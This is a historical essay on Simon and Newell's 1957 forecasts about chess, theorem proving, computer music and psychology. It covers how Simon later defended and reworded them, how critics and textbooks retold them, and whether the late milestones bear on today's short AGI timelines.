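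If "considerable aesthetic value" means that a piece pleases listeners who don't know where it came from, the music forecast came true in the 1990s, at about the same time as the chess forecast. But Simon predicted that critics would accept the music, and critics normally know who wrote what they review. Blind tests hide who wrote the music, so they cannot settle whether critics would value a machine's work as highly as good new music by people. On this stricter reading, neither Cope's imitations nor the songs of 2025 clearly fulfil the forecast.

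### What it means for a theory to be a program

The main source for the psychology forecast is the 1958 *Psychological Review* article in which Newell and colleagues set out their theory of problem solving. They proposed that explaining a piece of behaviour means giving a program that generates it. Such a program has memories that hold symbols, simple operations on those symbols, and exact rules for combining the operations. Anyone can run the program to find out what the theory predicts. By contrast, it is hard to deduce what a particular person will do in the next minute from only the claim that people solve problems through insight.

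They denied that they were comparing brains with electronic circuits and said that psychologists could have written such programs even if computers had never existed.

A theory of this kind could be tested in two ways. Researchers could compare people's performance with the program's precise predictions about which problems a person will solve and how long each will take relative to the others, or they could check whether people share the program's general features, such as breaking a problem into subproblems. The 1958 article attempted only the general comparison, because no suitable data existed for the precise one.

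The Logic Theorist was also an awkward first example, because its makers had built it to find proofs without fitting it to observations of people. Newell and colleagues knew the objection that two systems can produce the same result in different ways. They answered that no other theory was detailed enough to do the task, apart from hopelessly slow searches. Hao Wang's program weakened that answer within months by proving the same theorems quickly with a method clearly unlike human thought.

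### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Researchers need more than a person's answer to tell whether a program works as the person does. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked. A researcher uses the transcript, called a protocol, to infer the person's steps and compare them with the program's. This takes a good deal of interpretation, which Waterman and Newell later tried to automate with a program that described how a person's knowledge changed during the task.

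Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory published in 1971, give the example of a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At five a minute, trying them all would take about seven weeks without a break, yet many people find the answer in ten minutes or less. They do it by working on whichever column they already know most about:

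1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column.
2. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. E must therefore be 0 or 9, and T has already taken 0, so E is 9.
3. L + L + 1 gives R, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G plus a carry of 1 also gives R, so R is at least 7. Since 9 is taken, R is 7.
4. A + A plus a carry must give 9, so A is 4. L + L + 1 must end in 7 and produce that carry, so L is 8.
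5. In the left-hand column, 5 + G + 1 = 7, so G is 1.
6. The digits left are 2, 3 and 6. N + 7 must equal B + 10, so N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. A program that uses this heuristic has to fill in the letters in roughly this order, and so did all the people whose protocols Simon and Newell examined.

This is good evidence that people search selectively and take one step at a time. It is weaker evidence about anything else about how they think, because the puzzle largely determines the order of their steps. Simon and Newell accepted this, writing that watching people solve problems reveals a lot about the problems and only a little about the system that solves them.

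A better test is a case where people do something the problem does not require. De Groot's chess players followed one line of moves for a while, went back to the position on the board, and then started another. A program called MATER, which looked for checkmates, instead kept a list of promising positions and jumped to whichever looked best. MATER's method seemed much more efficient, but the players' method made a better theory of human chess. Simon and Newell argued that people can't keep such a list in mind because short-term memory holds only about seven symbols and storing one permanently takes five or ten seconds.

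The programs did not always match how people solved problems. When planning a proof in logic, people moved freely between a simplified version of the problem and the full one, but the simulation kept the two strictly apart.

### The first dozen years

In their 1971 review, four years after the forecast's deadline, Simon and Newell reported steady growth and said that their approach had "joined (or been joined by) the mainstream" of experimental psychology. They did not say that most theories in psychology were now programs, or anything close to it.

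Simon and Newell acknowledged gaps in the theory. Researchers had studied only three tasks intensively (chess, proofs in logic and letter puzzles like the one above), and all three have exact rules. The theory also covered only what happens after a person has decided how to represent the problem. It did not explain, for instance, how people realise that they should use arithmetic in the letter puzzle and start with the most constrained column. Simon and Newell said they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" to such questions. Two doctoral students had written programs that worked out how to approach a new task, one from the rules of a game and the other from examples in aptitude tests, but nobody had shown that people do it the same way.

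This is respectable progress for a new field, but three kinds of puzzle are a very small part of what the forecast covered. It applied to most theories in psychology, including those about emotion, personality, mental illness and child development.

### Why psychologists were slow to accept it

Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge that the psychology forecast was not fulfilled. They explain the delay by arguing that scientists often get theories from their tools, and that other scientists accept such theories only once they use the tools themselves. Psychologists, for example, had accepted the idea of the mind as a statistician after statistical tests became routine in their own work. On this account, most psychologists could not take programs seriously as theories until they had their own computers, from the late 1970s.

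Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies is their best example. Its co-founder George Miller was so sympathetic to the new psychology that Simon and Newell accused him and his co-authors of stealing their ideas. The centre used its own computer to run experiments, but as late as 1969 it had not simulated any thinking. In 1965–66 the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance.

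Simon found this account convincing, and had blamed the shortage of machines and software on most campuses. But in 1958 a committee that included him concluded that about 70 American campuses, most of those with large graduate programmes, already had adequate computers, as Newell and Simon reported at the time. The effort of using computers was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of them. Even at Carnegie, where there was money for simulation from about 1961, most of the younger psychologists Simon tried to recruit "did not become believers".

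The dates do not fully fit Gigerenzer and Goldstein's explanation. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the Apple II went on sale only in 1977, so some of the growth must have had other causes. Most psychologists eventually accepted the general idea that thinking is a kind of computation, which a psychologist can believe without ever writing a theory as a program.

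### "Qualitative statements about" programs

The forecast partly allowed for this, because its second half also counted qualitative statements about programs. Much of the 1971 review consists of such statements. Simon and Newell wrote it in ordinary English and said this translation from programming languages had probably lost some of the original's subtlety.

It is hard to decide which psychological theories count as statements about programs. In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists kept explaining things with pairs of opposites, such as nature versus nurture, conscious versus unconscious, and serial versus parallel processing. The theory that people process information serially is arguably a statement about the mind's program, but the theory that intelligence is mostly inherited is not, unless every claim about the mind counts as a claim about a program. By that standard, the forecast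 was already true in 1957.

Theories stated as equations are harder to classify. Signal detection theory, from the 1950s, treats noticing a faint sound as a statistical decision that balances false alarms against misses. It is easy to write as a program, but it came from statistics and doesn't describe the steps a mind goes through. Simon might have counted it, since he thought programs and differential equations had equal standing as theories. But counting it would replace his prediction with the much safer one that psychology would become more mathematical.

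In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* a language model called Centaur, which they had trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur does very well on the kind of precise test that Newell, Shaw and Simon had to put off in their 1958 article.

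But that article also required a theory to explain which processes people use. Centaur predicts behaviour, but it is not yet a theory of it by that 1958 standard, because nobody wrote its processes down or can easily read them from its billions of numbers. Critics also point out that it can repeat strings of digits far too long for any person to remember. As a theory of chess players, MATER had the same fault, since it relied on a memory that people don't have.

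The psychology forecast therefore failed by 1967 on both halves of its wording, unless the second half is read so broadly that almost any theory counts. The second half has since become much more accurate in the study of memory, reasoning and perception, where psychologists routinely describe the mind as storing, retrieving and processing information, but "most theories" is still too strong for psychology as a whole.

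## How Simon defended and revised the forecasts

Simon, who lived to see Deep Blue win and died in February 2001, never disowned the four forecasts. He and Newell defended them against Bellman in 1958, and he stood by them in *Fortune* in 1964 and was still defending them at 82. During those years he also made a prediction bolder than any of the four.

### "Within twenty years"

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon said that machines would be capable, "within twenty years", of doing any work that a man can do. He began that sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically" to separate what machines would be able to do from what it would pay to have them do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the passage.

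Simon relied on the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches in an hour, and a person can process ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs. But each trench the machine digs means 50 fewer invoices processed, whereas each trench a person digs means only ten fewer. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, more work gets done if the machines process invoices and the people dig trenches.

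Simon expected people to keep the jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some non-routine problem solving and some face-to-face services. They would do somewhat less of a company's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance of the system that did it.

Because of this context, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was clearly predicting human-level AI. The context does show that Simon was not predicting the end of human employment, but it does little to weaken the technical claim, since comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything. Read literally, the sentence means that machines would be able to do every human job by 1980. This is close to Simon's 1957 claim about the "visible future", which gave no date.

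Simon reprinted the essay in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which later writers often cite. The entry *simon-1965* in AGIRecord, an online collection of AI predictions, therefore gives the deadline as 1985. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, also dates the claim to 1965 in her memoir *This Could Be Important*, where she calls it "farfetched". The deadline was 1980 if counted from the first printing, and the forecast had not come true by either date.

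By 1983 Simon himself was describing machines that fell far short of what he had forecast. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reported a talk Simon gave to a business club in New York. Simon said that detecting people in a room, or counting them, was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics. He told anyone worried about a world full of robots not to expect one soon, and thought that people had "exaggerated a little bit" how fast things were changing.

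The economic half of the 1960 forecast had held up better. Simon told the club it was much easier to automate a college professor or a businessman than a bulldozer operator, whose job was among those he had expected people to keep. He still saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do.

### "A factor of four"

In a *New York Times* review of Simon's 1991 autobiography, *Models of My Life*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle complained that he barely acknowledged the four decades of controversy over AI and dismissed most of it as romantic resistance (Turkle (1991), in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*). A computer chess champion was by then more than 23 years overdue, but Simon told Sarah Boxer in a short interview printed with the review that he still felt good about the prediction: "Only the time frame was a bit short."

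He gave a fuller defence three years later to Doug Stewart of *Omni* magazine. According to Stewart (1994), in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, Simon said that all the predictions except chess had come true within the ten years, though one could "quibble" about the word "most" in the psychology forecast. But he did not restate the forecasts as he had made them:

| Forecast | As Simon made it in 1957 | As he restated it in 1994 |
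|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will be world champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer will be world champion |
| Theorem | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A computer will prove a significant theorem |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer will compose music of aesthetic interest |
| Psychology | Most theories will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories will be programs |

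Simon was speaking to a journalist, probably from memory, when he restated the forecasts. He made the psychology forecast stricter than the original, but he made the theorem and music forecasts much easier to satisfy.

In June 1994, Simon said his chess prediction was "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of ten. This was a new forecast, because no computer had yet beaten the world champion in a match, and it proved very accurate when Deep Blue won 39 and a half years after the banquet. But by 1994 Simon was predicting only three years ahead, and he could extrapolate from decades of steady progress, which nobody could do in 1957.

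### The 1998 e-mail and Newell's silence

In his 1998 e-mail to William Rapaport, 16 months after Deep Blue's victory, Simon defended the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that, "placed in the equivalent position today", he would make them again for the same reasons. He added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn," evidently aware of how this would sound.

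The second remark is easier to defend than the first, because a forecast can fail and still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. If Simon meant that he would repeat the forecasts knowing only what he knew in 1957, later events can't prove him wrong. But he based them on a handful of working programs and the speed of research, which were much better evidence that a computer would become champion some day than that it would do so within ten years. If he meant that he would make similar forecasts about another young field, he was ignoring how these turned out.

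Two years later he was less willing to give dates. Spice (2000), in *CMU's Simon reflects on how computers will continue to shape the world*, reminded him of the chess prediction and asked when a computer would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Simon saw "no deep reason" why one could not, but gave no date. He said he was less interested in forecasting than in the decisions that would lead people to use technology well.

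Newell shared responsibility for the forecasts but seems to have left no public defence of them like Simon's. He did describe the source of his confidence in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), where he recalled Oliver Selfridge's 1954 talk as a "conversion experience". He walked straight to Cliff Shaw's office, repeated the whole lecture, and spent the weekend designing a similar system to model air-defence crews. He said he had known "exactly how it was going to happen", which expresses certainty about the method but implies nothing about how long the work would take.

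Newell's later research suggests that he thought a good deal was missing from the early programs. Simon recalled that after the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and the NSS program, Newell concentrated more and more on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on them in the last decade of his life, with a system called Soar.

### Did three forecasts come true on time?

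Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was subjective. Simon replied that he had tested it by playing recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces, and they told him the music was aesthetically interesting. He pointed out that he had never said the music had to be great.

Hiding the composer was a sensible precaution against prejudice. But Simon picked the listeners, they gave their opinions directly to him, and people often call music "interesting" to be polite when they don't enjoy it. The suite was also already a year old at the time of the banquet, where Simon cited a judge's good opinion of ILLIAC's music. If that opinion was enough to fulfill the music forecast, the forecast was already true when he made it.

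The same is true of the theorem forecast. Simon did not tell Stewart which theorem he had in mind. The best candidates from the decade are the 1962 result on cubic residues, which people had chosen and planned, and SAM's lemma, a small result in a specialised field. If the forecast is stated without the words "discover" and "new", a supporter could point to the Logic Theorist's 1956 proofs.

When Simon wanted an example of machine discovery, he usually chose BACON, a program from the 1970s that looked for laws in data. He described it in 1983, 1994 and 2000. If two quantities rose together, BACON tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. It was looking for a result that stayed constant. Its makers gave it each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to go round (P). With the earth's values set to 1, the search goes like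 this:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

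Simon argued that BACON knew nothing Kepler did not know, so it must have had similar power. But BACON received only the two columns of data that mattered, while Kepler had to suspect that those quantities were connected. The example is good evidence that a few heuristics can do part of a scientist's work. It does not fulfill the theorem forecast, because the law was more than 350 years old and BACON came after the deadline.

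The word "most" matters in the forecast about psychology. Without it, Simon and Newell would have predicted only that some theories would be programs, and Newell, Shaw and Simon were already working on such theories in 1957. Simon's evidence was that the General Problem Solver and a number of other programs had won wide acceptance, which does not show that most theories in psychology were programs.

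### Too little effort, or machines that were too slow?

Simon offered Stewart what he called an "alibi" for the chess prediction. He said he had expected a huge increase in effort because the field was so exciting, but there wasn't one.

Some evidence supports this. Samuel said in 1964 that nobody had given chess enough time or thought, and Simon's own group left its program unfinished. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* lists John McCarthy, Newell, Claude Shannon, Simon, Ken Thompson and Alan Turing as having each put significant effort into computer chess. The problem therefore attracted talented people, but a few famous researchers working on it part of the time did not amount to a large programme.

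More effort would probably have produced a better program than Mac Hack by 1967. It is much less likely to have produced a champion, because playing strength depended heavily on computing power and programmers could test improvements only slowly on the machines of the day. Anyone who predicts when researchers will achieve something is also predicting how hard they will try, and the only condition Simon attached in 1957 was that the rules allow a computer to compete.

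He also blamed slow machines. After his death, *Astrobiology Magazine* assembled an imaginary dinner conversation from his remarks, which Vox (2003), in *Article*, reposted on a computer-chess forum. In it, Simon says of the chess prediction that he was "a little too far-sighted", but that there was "no way to do it" with machines as slow as the early ones. The magazine did not date the remark, so it is unclear whether he made it before or after he blamed a lack of effort. The two explanations don't fit together well, because more effort on programs would not have helped if the machines made success impossible.

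Blaming slow machines also raises a problem for Simon's theory of chess. He told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities at once. In 1957, Bernstein's program could already examine about 900 positions in three minutes. If strong play depended on choosing the right positions to examine, that computer was fast enough but lacked the knowledge to choose them.

Simon could have answered that choosing which positions to examine also takes a lot of computing. He and Munakata wrote in 1997 that recognising patterns in sights and sounds is perhaps the most demanding computing the human brain does (Seirawan and colleagues). A master who looks at 100 positions may therefore be doing an enormous amount of unconscious work to find them. This makes the excuse about slow machines more plausible, but it also means that the number of positions a master examines was a poor guide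 to how powerful a computer would need to be.

### Forecasts as encouragement

Hans Berliner, a chess master who later worked on the Hitech machine, often discussed the prediction with Simon. He recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki that Simon always said such predictions were important for science because they "galvanized the field" toward certain goals, and that Simon would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight.

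Simon's defence that the forecast was meant to galvanise researchers is hard to reconcile with his own account of chess, where the great increase in effort never came. Nor does the forecast seem to have drawn Berliner to computer chess. He had laughed at it, and Greenblatt's work on Mac Hack encouraged him to write a chess program. Simon did help by suggesting in 1967 that Berliner visit Carnegie Mellon, where he became a graduate student two years later. Simon had also hired George Baylor, a student who beat him at chess, to spend a summer working on chess machines.

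Leonardo's drawings show that a goal can inspire people even without a predicted date. Simon could have told the banquet audience that a computer champion was possible and worth working towards. Instead, he gave a date and presented it as a conclusion from the state of the research.

### Right direction, wrong date

Simon's best defence is that computers eventually did what he said they would. Chess took 40 years, four times as long as he forecast, but he was right about it when Dreyfus was using the weakness of chess programs to argue that computers were near their limits. Chess was also his most successful forecast. The theorem forecast took until May 2026, or 68 and a half years, nearly seven times as long as predicted. Critics have not clearly accepted a computer's music in the way he described, and most psychological theories are still not programs.

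Being right about the direction was also a limited achievement in chess, since even Samuel, who was far more cautious, did not rule out a championship program. He declined to say when it would come. Simon's forecast was unusual because it gave a date, so a defence that sets the date aside leaves out most of what he had added.

Simon did recognise a way he could be wrong about machines in general. When Stewart asked whether machines had limits that people did not, he said he knew of none, but that only experiments could settle the question and any boundary would show up "sooner or later". A task that every program kept failing would therefore have counted against him. But he did not say how long programs would have to keep failing, so a critic could never say that the test was over.

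The 1957 forecasts had a deadline of November 1967. When Stewart pressed him, Simon admitted that he had been wrong about chess, since no computer was good enough to be champion by then. He kept the deadline for the other three forecasts, but he loosened the wording of those on music and theorems and dismissed the word "most" in the one on psychology. Without these changes, he could hardly have called the whole exercise "highly successful".

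## How the forecasts became a cautionary tale, and what retellings changed

Simon changed the wording of the forecasts, and so did others. Critics, textbook writers and compilers of lists have quoted them since the 1960s to warn against AI optimism, and many left something out or got a detail wrong. Some of these changes make the forecasts look more foolish than they were, and others make them look more accurate.

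### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Dreyfus opened "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" with the forecasts when they still had two years to run. By the time he used them again, in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the forecasts had failed. He complained that the tenth anniversary had gone unnoticed, and that researchers had not compared the predictions with the results at any of their many meetings.

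Dreyfus thought the press and some researchers had led people to greatly overestimate what machines could already do. A 1968 press release advertised a $20 computer for children that could supposedly translate foreign languages and diagnose illnesses. Two years later, *Life* magazine quoted scientists who expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to fifteen years. Dreyfus answered that AI was "a promise and not an accomplished fact", which was fair in 1972.

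But Dreyfus also used the chess forecast to support a stronger claim about the limitations of digital computers. Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games for two years and seemed to have stopped improving, and he wrote that this was just what one would expect given those limitations. Eleven years later, the chess program Belle earned a master's rating. Simon had been overconfident, as Dreyfus said, but the limitations of digital computers were not the reason chess programs were still weak.

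When Hubert Dreyfus reissued *What Computers Can't Do* in 1992, he described it as "a view of a bygone period of history". The forecasts, once a warning to active researchers, had become part of the history of a research programme that he considered finished.

The British mathematician James Lighthill made a similar case to the Science Research Council, which had to decide how much AI research to fund. Lighthill (1972) criticised the field's "inflated predictions" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published the next year, but never mentioned Simon, Newell or their forecasts. His examples came from letters scientists had recently sent him. Some expected an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and some thought machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

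Lighthill advised comparing such claims with how past predictions had turned out, and he suggested chess as a test. After some 25 years of work, the best programs played like an "experienced amateur" at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He credited even this mostly to the people who had designed the evaluation functions. He had consulted Levy, McCarthy and Michie, all parties to the 1968 bet on whether a program would beat Levy. He also noted that a spectacular win over a strong player would help manufacturers sell computers, which gave them a reason to pay for one, as IBM did 25 years later.

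### Weizenbaum and the Fifth Generation

In October 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, used the 1957 talk to argue against a new campaign for AI funding. Japan had begun the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, make judgements and understand speech. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck had written a book urging the United States to respond with a project on the scale of the moon programme, and Weizenbaum reviewed it in The New York Review of Books.

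As an example of computer enthusiasts' earlier boasts, he quoted Simon and Newell's claim that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". If that had been true in 1958, he argued, the Japanese had little left to do. He thought their project had very little chance of full success if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. Bellman had made much the same complaint about "think" and "learn" a quarter of a century earlier.

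Weizenbaum quoted the claim about the "visible future" but none of the four forecasts, although their deadline had passed nearly sixteen years earlier. The forecasts would have been better evidence of overconfidence, because anyone could check that no computer was chess champion. The broader claim was closer to what the Japanese were promising, but it had no deadline, so Weizenbaum could only say that it was as "absurd" in 1983 as it had been in 1958.

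Feigenbaum was also an odd target for this warning, because he already believed that success on simple problems was not enough. Simon had directed his thesis, but in a scene Weizenbaum quotes from the book, Feigenbaum told an audience that included Simon and Newell that they were working on "toy problems" and should try real ones. His solution was to give programs much more knowledge about a particular subject, such as medicine.

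Weizenbaum's deeper objection was to the future the authors wanted. They looked forward to robots that would keep old people company and listen to their stories, and to much more precise weapons. He thought that the robots would lie to the old people by pretending to enjoy the stories, and that students should know their research would probably serve the military. The failure of earlier forecasts does not support this objection, which matters more if the machines work.

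### After Deep Blue

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could also cite the chess forecast as one that had come true. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) posted all four forecasts to an e-mail list that October because the list's members were making so many predictions of their own. He had copied the full wording from teaching notes by Alan Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh.

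Sullivan's informal post is more careful than most of the published retellings. He judged that the chess forecast had "arguably" come true, but noted that the official title had not been at stake. The closest match he could think of for the theorem forecast was EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, although he pointed out that the program had not discovered the theorem. He could not name any music that qualified and asked whether other members could. He found the psychology forecast hard to assess because psychology is so diverse.

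Other writers thought the victory proved little. An article in American Heritage (2001) reported that most people now thought it showed only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. The article left out the chess forecast but quoted Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a prediction that had plainly failed. The article was partly a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in 1999 that machines would rival human intelligence early in the new century. The writer had judged a contest for conversational programs and could always tell them from people after a couple of questions. This was good evidence about the programs of the time, but weak evidence about how long the problem would take to solve.

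### Textbooks, Mitchell and recent lists

Many students meet the forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (1)* (2025), whose Czech title means "AI and great expectations", copies the passage from the fourth edition, where it appears under the heading "A dose of reality". Russell and Norvig quote the "visible future" claim, mention the chess and theorem forecasts, and attribute Simon's overconfidence to early programs that did well on simple examples but almost always failed on harder problems.

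This lesson is more useful than a general warning against optimism because it identifies a mistake that other forecasters can avoid. It fits the Logic Theorist better than it fits chess, because the chess programs of 1957 were weak even by ordinary amateur standards, and Simon was relying more on how quickly the first results had come.

In his newspaper essay *The Machine Age*, Norvig (2011) compared the chess forecast with President Kennedy's promise to land a man on the moon and President Nixon's war on cancer, and asked how "these bold efforts" had fared. The comparison is a little unfair to Simon. Kennedy and Nixon were committing a government to a goal, whereas Simon was predicting what researchers would achieve and had no such programme behind him.

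The economics blog Conversable Economist argued in 2020 that the optimism of 1957 suggests the most imaginative experts may be so excited about progress that they underestimate the difficulties, though it does not prove that later optimism is wrong. This is a reason to doubt the dates experts predict, but it doesn't show how many years to add.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell aimed her warning at the public and the press as well as at experts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins with failed promises that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. It describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs bring confident predictions and money, then progress stalls and the money disappears. Mitchell uses Simon's twenty-year statement, which she correctly dates to 1960, rather than the four forecasts. She also reports that the Fifth Generation project ran into trouble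 because its systems could not cope with unfamiliar situations, so Weizenbaum had been right to doubt it.

Mitchell blamed the overconfidence on four mistaken assumptions:

- Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- A program that researchers describe with a word such as "learn" or "understand" does what the word means for people.
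- Intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body.

The first three fit the 1957 talk closely. Simon went from chess, theorems and music to the whole range of the human mind, and he described existing programs as machines that "think". Mitchell also quotes Simon's remark that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. That kind of quick recognition turned out to be very hard to program.

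Her account explains why a computer could become the best chess player in the world without being able to do much else. It is less helpful for predicting when a particular technology will arrive. She listed self-driving cars and conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved harder than expected, and people now use both every day.

Recent lists of failed predictions discuss the forecasts more briefly. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, part of an online AI course, says that studying such mistakes helps people "calibrate" their expectations of current forecasts. The chess entry in AGIRecord, a collection on the website Boys Who Cried AI, names both Simon and Newell and mentions that the forecast was one of four, but files it under "AGI". That label makes the forecast look worse by turning a prediction about one game into a failed prediction of human-level AI.

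### What the retellings changed

The most common change is to leave out Newell. The textbook, Norvig's essay and the course list name only Simon, although a note on the first page of Simon and Newell's paper describes the content as joint work. When Rapaport e-mailed Simon in 1998 about "your prediction", Simon replied about "our (four) predictions". Leaving Newell out makes the shared view of two leading researchers look like one man's boast.

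Some retellings also drop forecasts. Dreyfus quoted all four in 1965, but in his book he listed only chess, theorems and psychology, which he said Simon had predicted "among other things". Simon would probably have said that leaving out the music forecast made his record look worse, since he believed it had come true on time. But the omission slightly flatters him if, as some readers may think, critics have still not accepted a computer's music in the way he predicted.

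The textbook goes further and drops the forecasts about music and psychology, the two that are hardest to defend. It also makes the theorem forecast easier to meet by saying that a machine would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", without requiring the machine to discover it or the theorem to be new. Russell and Norvig can then write that the predictions came true, or approximately true, within 40 years, which is much kinder to Simon than the 1958 text allows.

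In his 2016 review, Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser chose a different set of examples, chess and music, and used them to interpret the "visible future" claim. He found the claim unclear but thought it sounded as if Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades. This seems a reasonable guess, and he noted that Simon had given no date.

By cutting the psychology forecast short at "qualitative statements", Conversable Economist makes it look much better, but the shortened version predicts almost nothing.

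*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* removes the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition" and puts a full stop after "champion". This makes the forecast look slightly worse, because the condition answers the objection that no computer has held the title.

The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* says Simon predicted that a computer would beat "a grand master" within ten years and was wrong by a factor of four. But Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, 31 years after the talk. The entry combines the easier goal of beating a grandmaster with the time it took to beat the world champion, which makes the forecast look worse.

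Hans Berliner's recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki wrongly describes the talk as Simon's 1956 inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon gave it at a banquet in November 1957. The wrong year moves the deadline to 1966, which hardly matters, but the wrong setting makes the forecast look more irresponsible, because an address by the society's president would have carried more authority than an after-dinner talk. Boys Who Cried AI counts from publication and gives the deadline as 1968, but the difference is too small to make Simon's forecast look better.

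Dreyfus connected the forecasts with the General Problem Solver, which he said "seemed to be opening up the era of artificial intelligence" when Simon made them. But later in the book, he dated that program's first successes to about two years after the Logic Theorist's results of 1957. The connection had some basis, because Simon and Newell had worked out the General Problem Solver's main heuristic before the banquet, though Simon described the Logic Theorist most fully. The connection makes the forecasts look worse, because Newell announced in 1967, the year of the deadline, that he was giving up the General Problem Solver.

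The most damaging change is merging the forecasts with the twenty-year statement. American Heritage replaces the forecasts with that statement and dates it to around 1967, when the forecasts were due. The course list prints it directly below the chess forecast. A reader could easily conclude that Simon promised human-level AI in 1957 and then kept postponing it. He did make both predictions, but the four forecasts were much narrower, and the chess forecast has come true.

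Weizenbaum made the smallest change when he wrote "the visible future" instead of "a visible future". His version sounds a little more definite, but the claim is essentially the same.

### How the four forecasts score

All four forecasts were due in November 1967. In this table, a lenient reading takes vague words such as "important" in Simon's favor, and a strict reading takes what he said literally.

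| Forecast | Due | Met on a lenient reading | Met on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov | Not met, because no computer has held the title |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | 2022, if AlphaTensor's result was important enough | May 2026, or October 2026 if the computer must also come up with the statement |
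| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | The 1990s, if pleasing listeners in a blind test is enough | Not clearly met |
| Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about them | 1967 | Not met, unless almost any theory counts | Not met |

It is fair to call the forecasts "all wrong" as Simon made them, since each one included the words "within ten years". The best argument against this is SAM's lemma, which a machine derived in 1966, but few mathematicians would call it an important theorem. Without that deadline, "all wrong" is no longer accurate, since computers have long been the best chess players and the theorem forecast has now come true even on a strict reading.

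"Right but late" is correct for the chess and theorem predictions, doubtful for the music prediction and so far wrong for the psychology prediction. How accurate Simon appears therefore depends on which predictions a retelling includes. The textbook mentions only chess and theorems, which both came true late, while American Heritage mentions only the twenty-year statement, which did not come true.

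## Whether the late milestones count against short AGI timelines

In 1957 two leading AI researchers expected a computer chess champion and an important machine-discovered theorem within ten years. Chess took 40 years and the theorem took more than 68. Some researchers now expect AGI, a much bigger achievement, within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. A common response is that experts were confident about AI before and were wrong by decades, so people should discount what they say now.

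The late milestones are a reason to put less weight on people who say AGI is close, but they are not direct evidence that it is far away. How much less weight depends on how typical Simon and Newell's mistake was and how closely today's forecasters resemble them.

### Past forecasts of human-level AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, searched online for predictions about AI and found 257 from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that more than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts both favoured this range, and so did the forecasters whose dates had already passed. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

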